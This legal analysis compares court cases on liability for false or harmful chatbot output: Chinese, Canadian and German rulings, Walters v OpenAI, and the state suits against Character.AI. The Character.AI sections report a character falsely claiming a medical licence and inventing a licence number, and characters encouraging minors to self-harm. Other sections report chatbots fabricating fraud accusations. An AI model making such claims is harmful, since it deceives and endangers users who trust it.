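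The point about control is less convincing than the others. A drinks company cannot foresee which of its bottles will explode, and product liability exists partly for such cases. The developer also decides how to train the model and when to release it, so it has much more influence over the error rate than over any single error.

The harm Liang alleged was purely financial, so the court would not treat the harm as wrongful in itself and asked whether the developer had breached a duty of care. It described three duties:

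1. The provider must strictly screen out toxic, harmful and illegal content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates content that the law forbids.
2. The provider must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong. Where important interests are at stake, it must also warn them at the relevant moment.
3. The provider must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry to make answers more reliable. It does not have to guarantee that they are accurate.

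The false campus was not illegal content, so the outcome depended on whether the developer had met the second and third duties. The developer had put notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. 浙江法治报 (2026) gives the wording as "内容仅供参考，请仔细甄别", roughly "content for reference only, please check carefully". The developer also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. According to CTILS, the developer had completed the security filings and assessments that China requires for such models, and gave evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found that these measures amounted to reasonable care.

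The court's finding on warnings is open to question. Choosing a college is an important decision, and a general on-screen notice does not warn users at the moment they receive a risky answer. The app also undercut the notice by standing by its answer and offering 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The FTC's deception test looks at the overall impression, so a court applying it would have to weigh the general notice against that specific assurance. The developer could reply that such an extravagant offer would make a reasonable user more suspicious.

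The technical standard is undemanding because CTILS describes it as the average level of the market. A Tsinghua University team reported in February 2025 that several popular models hallucinated in more than 19 per cent of cases in a factual accuracy test. If that is normal, a provider can be wrong about one question in five and still meet the standard. American judges have been unwilling to let an industry set its own standard in this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them. The court reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

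Liang also failed to prove loss. He claimed that the false answer had made him miss the chance to apply and that he had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the claim, but he gave no evidence of this. The court found that the answer had not substantially affected the decision about where to apply. Liang had disputed the answer in the same conversation, which supports that finding. Any missed place would also have been his sibling's loss rather than his own.

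### Strict liability and the user who cannot see inside

Xiao defends the fault standard mainly on policy grounds, arguing that heavy liability early in the technology's development could have a "chilling effect" and slow innovation, whereas a fault standard lets courts raise the required level of care as the technology improves. China's highest court takes a similar view. Dang (2026) reports in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* that the court's president told the national legislature in March 2026 that courts had respected the "margin for error" in technological innovation. On 7 September the court issued guidance making ordinary fault liability the general rule for harm caused by AI, unless existing law provides otherwise. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance is not legislation but carries considerable practical authority.

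The main objection is that users, like the washing-machine customer, cannot see the evidence they need to prove fault. Liang would have had to know how the app's retrieval software worked, how often it made mistakes, and what competitors did, while the developer could choose what to show the court. The new guidance deals with this problem in copyright cases, where a court may require a developer to produce its training records, but those records would be of little use to someone in Liang's position.

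Several Chinese scholars would keep the fault standard but make fault easier to prove. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, favours rules on disclosing evidence. Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, considers AI errors about identifiable people. Zhu would presume fault when the defendant is a business that processes personal information, so the business would have to prove that it took care. In other cases, the claimant would still have to prove fault. *AIGC大模型中内源性幻觉难题溯源与版权规制路径*, an article on copyright, would require providers to prove in court that they had dealt with hallucinations properly.

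A presumption of fault would answer the objection while placing only a modest burden on developers. The Hangzhou developer would still have won because it had its evidence ready, but a company that had tested nothing would lose. England's Misrepresentation Act already does something similar between parties to a contract. Strict liability would go further than is needed to answer the objection, because it would hold developers liable even if they could prove that they had been careful.

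Strict product liability would not have helped Liang, because a claimant must still prove harm and its cause, and he proved neither. The court's choice of standard will matter more to a later user who has lost money.

### Why Liang lost and Moffatt won

Moffatt asked Air Canada's own chatbot about the airline's fares and bought tickets because of the answer. Liang asked a general assistant about a college with no connection to the developer. Xiao's remark about customer service suggests that a Chinese court might have held the college to the answer if the college had put the same model on its admissions page.

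Reliance and loss explain even more of the difference. Moffatt paid for two flights and could calculate the discount he had missed. Liang did not believe the answer and could not show that it caused him any loss, so he would almost certainly have failed before the British Columbia tribunal as well.

Air Canada could also have checked its chatbot against its own fare rule, but the Hangzhou developer could not check its app's answers about every college in China. The promise of 100,000 yuan is different because it concerned what the developer itself would pay. If Liang had asked the same app about the refund terms for its paid version and subscribed because of a false answer, he would have been in much the same position as Moffatt, even though he was using a general assistant. What a company has invited people to rely on is therefore a better guide than the type of chatbot.

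These facts are enough to explain the two results, but the decisions differ on what counts as care. The tribunal in effect inferred carelessness, while the Hangzhou court examined the developer's precautions and accepted the industry's usual ones. A Chinese airline with a prominent warning and standard retrieval software might therefore defeat a negligence claim over a false fare rule, though a court could still hold it to the answer as its own promise. Nobody knows whether the Canadian tribunal would have excused Air Canada on evidence of similar precautions.

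The decisions are easier to reconcile on whether users should check a chatbot's answers. Xiao advises the public to confirm AI answers using several sources, while the tribunal did not expect Moffatt to do so. But Liang could check the app's answer against the college's own site, and did, whereas Moffatt was already on the website of the company that made the rule.

Neither case involved a user who believed a general assistant and lost money as a result. An applicant who missed a deadline because the app gave the wrong date could prove the harm that Liang could not, but under the Hangzhou approach would still have to show that the developer's warnings or technical measures were inadequate. CTILS reports that the court would require stronger technical safeguards if the app gave medical advice or psychological counselling.

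## German rulings on Google's AI search summaries and on Grok

Moffatt and Liang both sued over answers they had received. In two German cases, the claimants were organisations that an AI system had described falsely to other people. They asked the courts to stop the statements rather than award damages, so they did not have to prove carelessness.

### The publisher and the scam warning

Google often shows an "AI Overview" above its ordinary search results. In it, a language model summarises web pages and links to them. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court Munich I (Landgericht, or LG, München I) held Google directly liable for false statements in two of these summaries. According to LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), the claimants were a publishing house that sells through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a related company that publishes books and magazines on technology and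 history.

When someone typed the name of the shop Verlagshaus24 into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". In January 2026 that search produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later another summary added unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold packages". The summaries had apparently attributed other companies' practices to the publisher. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publisher.

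The publisher complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publisher then used. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar summary. By the time of the judgment, the text had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

The court issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat eight claims about the publisher and seven about the related company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It refused to ban two other claims. One was that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging and the publisher had not shown to be false. The other was that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means. The judges held that neither summary contained this claim, although the last sentence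 of the first summary, as the judgment reproduces it, is almost identical.

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). An appeal against an interim order can go no further than the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, could decide the question only in a full lawsuit.

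### Why the summary was Google's own statement

The publisher relied on its right of personality. German courts derive this right from the constitution, and it protects the reputation of companies as well as people. The case did not involve unfair competition law, which was the basis of the Hamm ruling against the cosmetic clinic. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual.

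In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a search engine has to act against an unlawful page only after someone points out an obvious violation, because no operator can check the whole web in advance and nobody can use the web sensibly without search engines. Google wanted the same rule to apply to its AI summaries because, in its view, they only present other people's information. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google later told a news site that the summaries "reflect" what is already on the web.

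The judges disagreed because the summaries had their own wording and structure, including a "Yes", a list of the scam's features and advice on what to do. Above all, they contained claims that none of the linked pages made, such as a supposed connection between the publisher and the other firms. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. For the same reasons, Google could not use the EU's exemption for companies that store content supplied by others.

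The court also explained why the 2018 rule did not fit. Google can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting the people who wrote them, and people can navigate the web with ordinary search results alone. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, many victims would have no remedy. The publisher, for example, could not sue the law firm, which had never mentioned it. This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, because otherwise there might be no one liable for a claim that first appeared in the summary.

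Google also lost on claims it could trace to real complaints. It submitted customer reviews describing unpleasant service and paid subscriptions that never arrived. The judges said that the model had turned these reviews into its own statements. Google therefore had to show that damaging factual claims were true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough to do so.

The ruling is less strict than some headlines suggested. The judges thought a duty to check a summary might arise only once someone complains, but they did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. The appeal court could therefore uphold the order and still give Google time to correct errors that nobody has reported.

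### Two views of the person searching

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that the links let users check a summary and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that both points were true. But a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline. The summaries were complete in themselves and contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check them. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

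Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a perfume distributor objected to summaries that named cheap imitations of its brands. The published text does not name the defendant, but the product is recognisably Google's. The court held that a reasonably attentive user sees the summaries as a new format for search results and does not expect the operator to create content of its own. It also found that the operator does not control the content of a summary, because it depends on what other people have published.

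Much of the difference comes from the legal claims. A trade mark claim depends on whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication, and the distributor did not complain that the AI had invented anything. The courts' views of the user are also compatible, since a person can know that a summary comes from other websites and still trust it to report them correctly. Their views on control are harder to reconcile, because the Berlin court's account works for a faithful summary but cannot explain one that connects two companies when no website had connected them.

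### Grok and the association

Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X from an account in its own name. In August 2025 it replied to a German user with a list of institutions that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

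The Hamburg Regional Court banned the claim by interim injunction, again with fines of up to €250,000 (LG Hamburg, *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025*, 2025). The claim was damaging in its context, so xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as false.

The court treated the statements as xAI's own, even though an AI had written the post, because xAI had presented them on its account. It also noted that Grok describes its statements as based on facts, which leads users to give them extra weight.

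The Grok order is a weak precedent. The court held no hearing, xAI did not contest the facts, and the reasoning on responsibility is two sentences long. The facts were also simpler than in the Google case. Grok's reply was a single public post, still online when the court ruled, and xAI could delete it, whereas Google's model writes a new summary for each search.

### Stopping a statement and paying for it

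Both orders rest on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which was written to protect property. For example, it lets a landowner demand that a neighbour stop flooding the garden, even if the neighbour was not careless. Courts also apply it by analogy to reputation. The claimant has to show an unlawful interference and a risk that it will happen again, and one violation is normally enough to show that risk.

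A defendant can usually remove that risk only by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had not signed one. It pointed out that the summaries had changed, but the judges replied that nobody could rule out the algorithm producing the old claims again, so on this point a language model's unpredictability counts against the company that runs it.

Ignoring fault makes sense for an order to stop, because the order burdens an innocent speaker little and nobody has a legitimate interest in repeating a false factual claim. Damages compensate for past harm, and to get them under section 823 of the Code, the publisher would have to prove intent or negligence, and a loss such as cancelled orders. It would have a decent argument for negligence after 2 February, since the court found that Google had not compared the summary with its sources even after the complaints. For January,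 it would have to show that Google should have prevented the error before anyone reported it, which raises the same questions about testing as Moffatt's case against Air Canada.

Fault matters again if a company breaks an order, because German courts impose fines only for culpable breaches. The Hamm order against the clinic states this expressly. If Google blocked summaries about the publisher and one still appeared because a user had misspelled the name, Google could argue that it was not to blame.

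### Why Walters lost in Georgia

Mark Walters, an American radio host, had to prove much more when he sued OpenAI for defamation. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that after several failed attempts ChatGPT invented an allegation that Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, realised within 90 minutes that this was false and never published it.

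On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes much of the order, which gives three independent grounds:

1. **Disclaimers.** A defamatory statement has to communicate what a reader would take as actual facts. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and knew that this version's information ended before the lawsuit began. The judge held that a reasonable user in his position would not have believed the answer without checking it.
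2. **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to hallucinate, but the judge replied that this would be strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect OpenAI. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert described its efforts against errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this.
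3. **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. Dickstein and Petersen (2025), in *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, explain that this admission defeated the presumption of harm that normally follows a false accusation of crime. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Under OpenAI's terms of service, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy", and AEI, an American think tank, thinks the ruling gives companies an incentive to disclose problems with accuracy. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will no longer succeed. The ruling does not go that far, because it depends heavily on what Riehl knew. A reader who had never noticed an error in ChatGPT's answers, and who asked about an event its training data could have covered, might reasonably have believed the answer. Goldman also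 objects that the judge measured OpenAI's care against an industry standard that OpenAI, because of its size, more or less sets itself.

In Germany, the lack of any loss would not have mattered, and OpenAI would probably have had to prove that the accusation was true. The court would also have asked how an average reader understood the answer. OpenAI's warnings might still have helped it, since the Munich judges stressed that Google's summaries contained none. American courts have traditionally refused to ban a libel before a full trial, so they offer little equivalent to the German remedy. The main reason to sue there is to recover damages, which require proof of fault.

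### What a misled reader could claim

All these claimants sued over falsehoods about themselves. Suppose instead that a subscriber believed the Munich summary, stopped paying valid bills and had to pay a debt collector's charges. She could not rely on a right of personality, because the summary contained nothing false about her. Section 823 does not normally cover purely financial loss caused by carelessness. Since 2022 German unfair competition law has given consumers a claim for damages, but only if the violation was intentional or negligent.

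That law also requires the false statement to be a commercial practice, meaning conduct aimed at promoting the sale of someone's goods or services. The clinic's chatbot in the Hamm case clearly met this condition, since it offered an appointment in the same answer. LG Berlin II held that the perfume summaries promoted the imitators' sales only incidentally, because the operator received no payment for naming them. A summary that warns people away from a publisher has even less to do with promoting sales.

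The reasoning about responsibility carries over more easily to a business that uses AI to talk to its own customers. The Hamm judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, drew on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice decision about software that assembled contracts from users' answers. That court treated the contracts as the provider's own work, although nobody had reviewed each one. The clinic also argued that it had no duty to prevent errors it could not foresee. The Hamm judges replied that this limit protects businesses such as online marketplaces, which answer for the wrongs of third parties, and that a chatbot is not a third party. They did not apply a 2013 ruling on a search engine's autocomplete suggestions because German courts no longer use the form of liability it dealt with in unfair competition cases. The washing-machine shop would probably fail with the same arguments if its chatbot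 promised a five-year warranty.

If Google's summary told the customer "five years" instead, the statement would not be the shop's, and under the Munich court's reasoning it would be Google's. But the shop has little reason to sue over an error that makes its product look better, and the customer would face all the obstacles just described. Personality rights therefore don't protect buyers from many of the errors most likely to mislead them.

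### Sixteen thousand errors a second

In *The Guardian*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders welcomed the Munich ruling. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on more than five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, since 10 per cent of five trillion is 500 billion errors a year, or about 15,855 a second.

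The estimate assumes, however, that every search shows a summary. It also assumes that the 10 per cent figure holds for real searches, but Schneier and Sanders attribute that figure to unnamed tests from earlier in 2026, whose questions may be harder or easier. The estimate depends heavily on both assumptions.

| Share of searches that show a summary | Errors a second at a 10% error rate | Errors a second at a 1% error rate |
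|---|---|---|
| All | 15,855 | 1,585 |
| Half | 7,927 | 793 |
| One in five | 3,171 | 317 |

Even the lowest figure amounts to ten billion faulty summaries a year. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that most would be harmless. Popular searches would also repeat the same error many times. The figures also depend on what the tests counted as an error. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found both incorrect information and facts that the cited sources did not support, but an unsupported fact may still be true.

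The Munich order looks very small compared with these numbers. It covers a handful of claims about two companies and came 115 days after the publisher's first complaint. On Schneier and Sanders's figures, Google would have shown about 158 billion faulty summaries in that time. German courts generally extend such orders to rewordings with the same meaning, so Google cannot avoid the order by changing a few words. But the order does not protect other businesses that the model confuses with fraudsters. Each has to discover the summary and pay a lawyer before it can get its own order.

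Any larger effect will come from the cost of many such claims. Google could reduce the number of claims by having software check each summary against its sources before displaying it, much as the judges suggested. This should catch an invented connection between two companies, but not a false accusation that the model copied accurately from a website. A cheaper precaution would be to show no summary when someone searches for a company's name together with "scam". That would protect Google, but people dealing with real fraudsters would lose an accurate warning. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability may make some uses of AI unprofitable, but they do not discuss what users would lose when accurate summaries disappear.

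## Chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors

The chatbot in the Hamm case gave two real doctors a title they did not hold. Pennsylvania is suing over a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor on Character.AI, a website and app run by the California company Character Technologies. Kentucky's lawsuit is broader and mostly concerns what the company told the public about safety. Both states rely on laws much older than the company, and neither has to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

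### The investigator and "Emilie"

Character.AI users have created more than 18 million characters. They choose a character's personality, and the company's language model writes what the character says. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how a state investigator tested one of these characters.

The investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many results, and he chose Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could do the assessment to see whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

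The character also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and full registration with the UK's regulator of doctors. When asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes, mentioned a "stint in Philadelphia" and gave the licence number PS306189, which is not a valid number for a doctor in the state.

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) summarises the remark about medication as a claim that the chatbot was authorised to prescribe. The quoted reply is narrower because it answers a question about an assessment, but a patient could easily take it to cover prescribing too. In the state's account, the character never did the assessment or named a drug.

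The chatbot claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence only when asked directly. A model playing a doctor is likely to say yes because that answer fits the role. The Hamm judges left open the effect of leading questions, but this was a reasonable question that a careful patient would ask before trusting a psychiatrist. The most cautious users are therefore the most likely to receive the false answer.

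By 17 April the platform had counted about 45,500 interactions with Emilie. The state does not say how many people were involved or how many of them believed they were talking to a doctor. It also alleges that other characters on the platform claim to be health care professionals.

### A licensing law instead of fraud

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine or to "attempt to offer" to practise it. A court can order an offender to stop at the request of the State Board of Medicine, and the board does not have to show that anybody was injured or that the offender intended to deceive. The board needs to prove even less than the FTC does in a deception case, because the Act does not require that the false claim be likely to affect a consumer's choice. Legislators wrote licensing laws to keep unqualified people away from patients before any harm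 happens.

According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the state argues both that the company practised medicine without authority and that it represented itself as holding a licence. A warning to users does little to help the company against the first argument, because practising without a licence is normally illegal even if the patient knows about it. A warning is much more relevant to the second, because it can show that the chatbot is playing a role, like an actor who plays a doctor on television, and not claiming to be a doctor.

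The weaker part of the state's case is its claim that the company itself practised medicine. The Act applies to persons, and Emilie is not a person, so the state accuses Character Technologies of practising medicine by "allowing" a character to talk to the public while claiming to be a doctor. Allowing something is not usually the same as doing it, and a landlord who rents an office to a fake doctor does not practise medicine. But in that case the board could pursue the fake doctor. Here it could pursue only the company, whose model wrote the answers, or the user, who invented the character and probably never saw them.

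The state wants an order stopping the company's chatbots from practising medicine, starting with a preliminary injunction that would apply while the case continues. An order banning every character described as a doctor would also end harmless stories set in hospitals. The company could instead let characters play doctors but make the model drop the role when a user asks about a real licence or describes real symptoms. The model would sometimes misjudge which symptoms were real, but a question about a licence number is fairly easy to recognise.

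### What Kentucky says about the company and its characters

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. The case rests largely on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices in trade. Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes allegations about both what the company said about its product and what the characters said to users, and these two kinds of statement raise different legal questions.

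Kentucky alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment and called children's safety a "top priority", while the product lacked parental controls and effective age checks. People wrote this marketing, so a court can easily attribute it to the company, but the claims are vague. "Harmless" is the state's word, and in the marketing phrase quoted beside it, the company claims only that people use the product to "connect, learn, and tell stories". A court might treat "top priority" as a boast that no reasonable parent would rely on. The company's announcement that it would "remove" open-ended chats for under-18s from 24 November 2025 is easier to test. Kentucky alleges that a child could get round the restriction by entering a false date of birth.

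Kentucky alleges that some Character.AI characters called themselves "psychologists", "therapists" or "doctors" and gave minors mental health advice. The state filed an unredacted version of its complaint in October. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports examples of characters insulting a user's appearance and encouraging self-harm. It is not clear how these chats came about.

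Most of these remarks are cruel or dangerous but not false. An insult is not a misrepresentation, and bad advice is one only if it states or implies a false fact. The remarks therefore matter to a deception claim mainly as evidence that the company's safety assurances were untrue. A chatbot's statement that it is a doctor is different because it is itself false. Kentucky can also argue that exposing children to such chats was unfair, but its statute defines "unfair" as unconscionable, which is a demanding test.

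Kentucky doesn't need to prove a guilty mind to establish deception, but the defendants' state of mind affects how much they might pay. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. Kentucky tries to show that the founders knew the risks by pointing to their earlier work at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google withheld from the public over safety concerns, and by quoting Shazeer's plan to "launch as fast as we can". This is evidence that they were in a hurry and generally aware of danger, but not that they knew any particular assurance was false. Horwitz describes a more specific warning, a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a character had become aggressive and urged the user towards suicide. Anyone at the company who read that email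 and went on advertising the product as safe for children would be in a much worse position.

The penalties could be very large. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Character.AI's records showed more than 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18 by March 2025. Kentucky has about one in 74 of the US population, so its share would be roughly 28,000 accounts. If a court counted each account as one wilful violation, the penalty would be about $56 million. A court might well count differently, and it would first have to find that the violations were wilful.

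### When the notice says fiction and the character says it is licensed

Character Technologies' main defence is that nobody should take its characters literally. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called them "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and pointed to "prominent disclaimers in every chat". *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that these disclaimers tell users that characters are not real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction", and that users should not rely on them for professional advice.

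According to Dechert, the company argues in part that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a good answer to a claim in deceit or negligent misrepresentation, and a similar argument worked for OpenAI against Walters. It does not answer the state cases, because neither Pennsylvania nor Kentucky has to prove reliance. The notices still matter there because they affect what a reasonable user would think the character meant.

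The company has a reasonable case on that question. "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a role-play. Many of the platform's characters are plainly fictional, and users can also invent characters for themselves, as the investigator did before he spoke to Emilie. The company could argue that he had joined a scene between two made-up people, and that the false licence number was part of the fiction.

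Unlike a film, the chatbot answered questions from its audience. The investigator described symptoms and then asked about a licence in his own state. Someone who really was depressed could type the same words and would receive a specific answer, with a licence number that looked as if it could be checked. The notice was general and appeared in every chat regardless of what the character said, while "I actually am licensed in PA" was a direct reply to this user. A reader might reasonably conclude that the name and personality were invented but that the service had a qualified professional behind it. Under the FTC's approach, one such false but reasonable reading is enough for liability.

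The company also had reason to know that some users were unsure whether they were talking to a real person. Kentucky quotes the company's help pages as saying that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". The web address Kentucky gives for that page shows that it answers a question about a character that started speaking as if a real person were at the keyboard. The company can use the page as further evidence that it told users the truth. But users do not look for a page like that if the notice in the chat has answered their question, and a user who never finds it has only the character's claims to rely on.

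On these facts, the notice is probably enough for an adult who came to play a game, but probably not for someone who is ill and sincerely asks if the doctor is real. The law has no fixed rule for choosing which of these users to judge the notice by. The FTC considers how a practice affects a particular group only if the seller targets that group, and Character Technologies would say it targeted people who wanted entertainment. But its search function offered these characters to anyone who typed "psychiatry".

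Researchers could replace much of this guesswork with a survey. They could show the conversation to two groups of users, one with the notice and one without, and ask each person whether a licensed professional had been involved. In American false advertising cases between competitors, courts have often treated a misleading impression among 15 to 20 per cent of the people surveyed as enough. Pennsylvania's factual allegations consist of one conversation between the chatbot and an investigator who was not deceived. That may be all its licensing law requires, but it is little evidence of what ordinary users would believe.

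Some legislators want to stop companies from relying on such notices. Dechert describes a New York bill under which an operator could not escape liability merely by telling people that its chatbot is not human. The state's Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. The company might argue that the bill's wording does not cover a fiction notice, which also warns that the content is untrue. Alston & Bird describe a federal bill, introduced in March, that would forbid companies to let a chatbot imply that it holds a licence in medicine, law or several other professions. The bill would let affected individuals sue, a right that neither the FTC Act nor Pennsylvania's petition gives them.

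### Section 230 and words that no user wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a website is generally not liable for a defamatory comment that a visitor posts. Cohen, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, predicts that Character Technologies will use this defence against Pennsylvania. If the defence worked, the court would not decide what users believed.

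The protection covers only other people's content, so a company loses it for material it is responsible for creating or developing "in whole or in part". Emilie's profile is fairly clearly protected if, as the company maintains, a user wrote it. The licence number is not, unless that user also supplied it. As far as anyone has shown, the number first appeared when the company's model generated it in reply to the investigator.

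The company's best argument is that its model only filled in a part that a user had designed. An instruction to play a psychiatrist more or less invites a claim to be qualified. But the user is responsible only for the idea of a psychiatrist, and the company is still at least partly responsible for the chatbot's statement about Pennsylvania. Google's similar argument in Munich failed because its summaries contained claims that no source had made. At a US Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside section 230 for much the same reason. The court did not decide the point, but an Associated Press report in Newsday notes that the growing number of lawsuits against AI companies could push courts to settle it.

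Section 230 gives the company little protection for its own marketing. The company itself said that safety was a "top priority", so Kentucky can pursue a claim over that statement even if a court attributes what the characters say to the users who designed them.

### Garcia and the question of free speech

The other defence that could end a case early is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech. Only one federal court has considered it in a lawsuit against Character Technologies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app, died by suicide. Moen (2026) recounts the case from the court record in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law.

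On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, including one under Florida's consumer protection statute. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the characters' output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

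The judge decided only that the company had not yet persuaded her that chatbot output was speech, not that the output was unprotected. The parties announced a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, the day before Kentucky sued, and Garcia dropped the case for good on 15 October. The settlement terms are not in the court record. No court therefore answered the question with full evidence, and a ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida would not bind judges in Pennsylvania or Kentucky. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on another case in which OpenAI has raised the same defence.

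Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it did not have to claim the characters' words as its own expression. That claim would have undermined any later argument under section 230 that the words came from somebody else.

Even if the output is speech, the states can still win. American courts do not protect misleading commercial speech, so a free speech defence would fail against most of Kentucky's claims about marketing. Emilie's claim to hold a licence is harder to classify as commercial speech because the character was not selling anything. Character.AI is free to use, with an optional subscription at $9.99 a month that mainly buys faster service. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, so a false claim about one's own honours can be protected. The main opinion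 distinguished such lies from fraud and from impersonating a government official. Falsely claiming a medical licence seems closer to impersonation, because the state grants that authority and patients depend on it. A fictional doctor in an obvious story is protected, however, so the free speech defence also depends on what the user understood.

### A sale before a verdict

As of 7 December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on Pennsylvania's request for an injunction or on Kentucky's allegations. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The orders that may matter most to both cases have come from a bankruptcy court in Delaware.

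Two days later, a large group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what they would expect of any buyer, including removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or lawyers and ending misleading claims about safety. They had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy. The court approved the sale rules on 4 November, after the judge indicated he would overrule the states' objections to them. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract for bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions. The court could still add some of these conditions when it approves a sale.

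The company announced the winners of the auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the platform, including its models, and intends to keep it running. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The two bids total less than the $56 million that Kentucky might seek on the generous count above. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them at the end of the month.

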